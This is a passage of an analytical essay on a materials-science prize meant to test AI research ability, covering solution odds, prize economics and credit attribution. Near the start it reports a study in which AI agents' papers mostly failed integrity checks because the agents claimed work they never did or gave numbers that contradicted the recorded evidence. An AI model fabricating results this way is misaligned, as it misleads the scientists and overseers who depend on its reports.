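The most direct evidence against an easy transfer is an October paper, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), which tested nine frontier agents on open research problems. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to their own work, and the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Each agent wrote 15 papers, on subjects including materials science and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity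 check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

These tasks were presumably much easier than the prize problems, yet the agents failed at them in the same autumn that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Part of the gap may reflect the agents' dishonesty rather than their ability. A proof assistant immediately rejects an invented step, so an agent gains nothing by inventing one, but a simulation result is much easier to make up. With stricter checking, the same agents might have done better science, though the results don't show how much better.

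AI's success in mathematics will probably carry over to DFT first, because its tests cost the least. If AI solved the DFT problem but made no progress on the others for several years, the most likely explanation would be a shortage of measurements.

### What five problems can measure

A prize that pays only for complete solutions gives a very coarse measurement. The table compares five problems with a list as long as the Erdős one, assuming that AI has the same chance of solving each problem within some period and that success on one doesn't affect the others.

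| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of no solutions among 5 | Expected solutions among 353 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 4 |
| 2.5% | 88% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 35 |
| 20% | 33% | 71 |
| 45% | 5% | 159 |

The 2.5% row uses the success rate on the Erdős problems. Models with that success rate on the prize problems would still have an 88% chance of solving none of the five. Even if the success rate rose tenfold, from 1% to 10%, all five would more likely than not remain unsolved. A few years without a winner would therefore be weak evidence that AI had stalled, but even one solution that a model found by itself would strongly suggest progress.

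The company could learn more by grading partial solutions, and Sridhar's interest in the entries suggests it might do so. Some of the problems have a natural scale for measuring progress. A machine-learned potential gave 26 times the measured number of dangling bonds at the silicon interface, and an entry that reduced the ratio to five would clearly be progress. For DFT, judges could track the average error in band gaps.

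The cuprates have no single number like this. A theory that explains the dome but not the pseudogap isn't necessarily half right, because a wrong mechanism can produce a dome too. Welleck's approach might work better here. Experts would write down the necessary conditions in advance, and judges would count how many each entry met.

Entries are also an unreliable sample. A laboratory with a good partial result might publish it without entering, while people with weak results might enter because they lose little by doing so. If the entries got better between 2027 and 2028, better models or better entrants could explain it. The company would get a clearer comparison by repeating its own trial every six months, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget, and publishing every result.

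Even then, the five problems would leave out a lot of useful work. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes CrysVCD, a component that MIT researchers added to AI design models to help them generate stable, practical materials. CrysVCD could save much of the time and money that researchers spend screening out unusable designs, but it wouldn't solve any of the five problems.

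### A human solution with AI help

Discovered Materials will pay a professor as readily as an AI lab, so an award won't by itself show how much an AI model contributed. One physicist might use a model only to write code, while another might get the central idea from a model and spend a year checking it.

Scientists already disagree about how to describe such work. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like a microscope. Some observers object that this doesn't fit how science works, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

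The company could avoid much of this argument by asking prize winners for complete logs of their work with AI. It could then run the same model 20 times with the same papers and software, but without the human's suggestions. If the model found the solution in several runs, it could do the work alone. If it never did, the human's contribution was probably essential.

What a win would show also depends on the kind of AI used. For example, the DFT prize might go to a successor to Skala that people designed and trained. That would confirm that machine learning is useful in physics, which is no longer in much doubt, but it would not show that a general model can do research.

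### Is $200,000 enough?

Each $200,000 prize is too little to pay for a serious attempt at most laboratories. It would cover a postdoctoral researcher for perhaps two years, including overheads, and is paid only after success. The Columbia project on grain growth has $1.8 million, nine times as much, and that funding does not depend on solving the problem first. Governments and investors are spending far more on finding materials. Stan (2026), in *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*, reports that the US Commerce Department is paying SandboxAQ to invent chip materials without rare earths or PFAS (long-lasting fluorine compounds). The award is 2,500 times the size of one prize, though the government gets a stake in the company in return.

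Someone who cared only about the money would enter if

chance of winning × $200,000 > cost of the attempt

The expected winnings could never cover the cost of a $1 million experiment, but they would cover a $300 attempt by an AI agent with just a 0.15% chance of success. The prize therefore gives people a much stronger reason to run AI models on the problems than to build new equipment. That suits a test of AI reasoning but does little for problems that need new measurements, and those problems could stay unsolved however good the models become.

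Money isn't the only reason people enter. In 2004, Mojave Aerospace Ventures won the $10 million Ansari X Prize by sending a reusable crewed spacecraft into space twice within two weeks. Paul Allen had spent more than $20 million funding the project.

The economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas found similar behaviour in a larger sample, the prizes for new technology that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. The prizes attracted more competitors and seem to have improved the quality of patents, and medals mattered more than cash. AI labs and most physicists would probably care more about being first to explain the cuprates than about $200,000.

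Prizes can also reach people a company would never think of hiring. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website for research contests, often after failing to solve them internally. Participants solved about 30% of them, and were more likely to succeed when the problem was far from their own field. The University of Illinois contest on light-resistant molecules drew some people with no background in chemistry, and an 18-year-old in India finished in the top 20.

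More entrants don't always improve a contest's results. In a study of more than 9,000 software contests, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Lakhani found that extra competitors made each person try less hard. They still improved the best result when it was unclear how to solve the problem, because somebody was more likely to hit on an unusual approach. It is also unclear how to solve the cuprate problem, but people usually finish software contests within days or weeks, so the finding may not apply to a problem that could take years.

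Paying in stages would make long projects more attractive. A US prize for affordable materials that conduct electricity or heat better is run in stages (American-Made Challenges, *Official Stage 2 Rules*, 2022). Stages also let organisers see how far each team has got, which is what Sridhar wants to know about AI.

### What the company gains

Discovered Materials pays out nothing until somebody wins. If each problem had a 5% chance of being solved in the next few years, the expected payout would be $50,000. The prize has brought the company, which Y Combinator lists as a team of two, coverage from outlets including TechCrunch and the Hindustan Times. The company is also hiring, and the prize should put it in touch with people who work on the problems it cares about.

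The entrants' ideas may be worth more to the company than the publicity. It could use a better density functional or a method for designing heat conductors in its own simulations, and even a losing entry might contain something valuable. This doesn't make the prize insincere, but entrants have good reason to ask who may use an unsuccessful entry before they submit one.

The company also has a business reason to want an honest measure of AI progress. Sunil says that Mohapatra, the investor who led its seed round, expects predicting new substances to become a commodity business as models improve. The company's own benchmark gives some support to this view, since all seven general models found crystals with the right computed properties. If he is right, competitors will be able to generate similar lists of predicted substances cheaply, and companies will have to make their money from the steps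 after prediction.

Those steps are difficult. Mohapatra compares the search to "playing whack-a-mole with atomic structures", because a material is useful only if all its properties are right at once. Discovered Materials hopes to patent the use of its materials in chips or the processes for making chips with them. It has released the more than 500 predicted materials in its benchmark for anyone to study. If general models began to solve the prize problems, the company would have to rely even more on its laboratory and patents.
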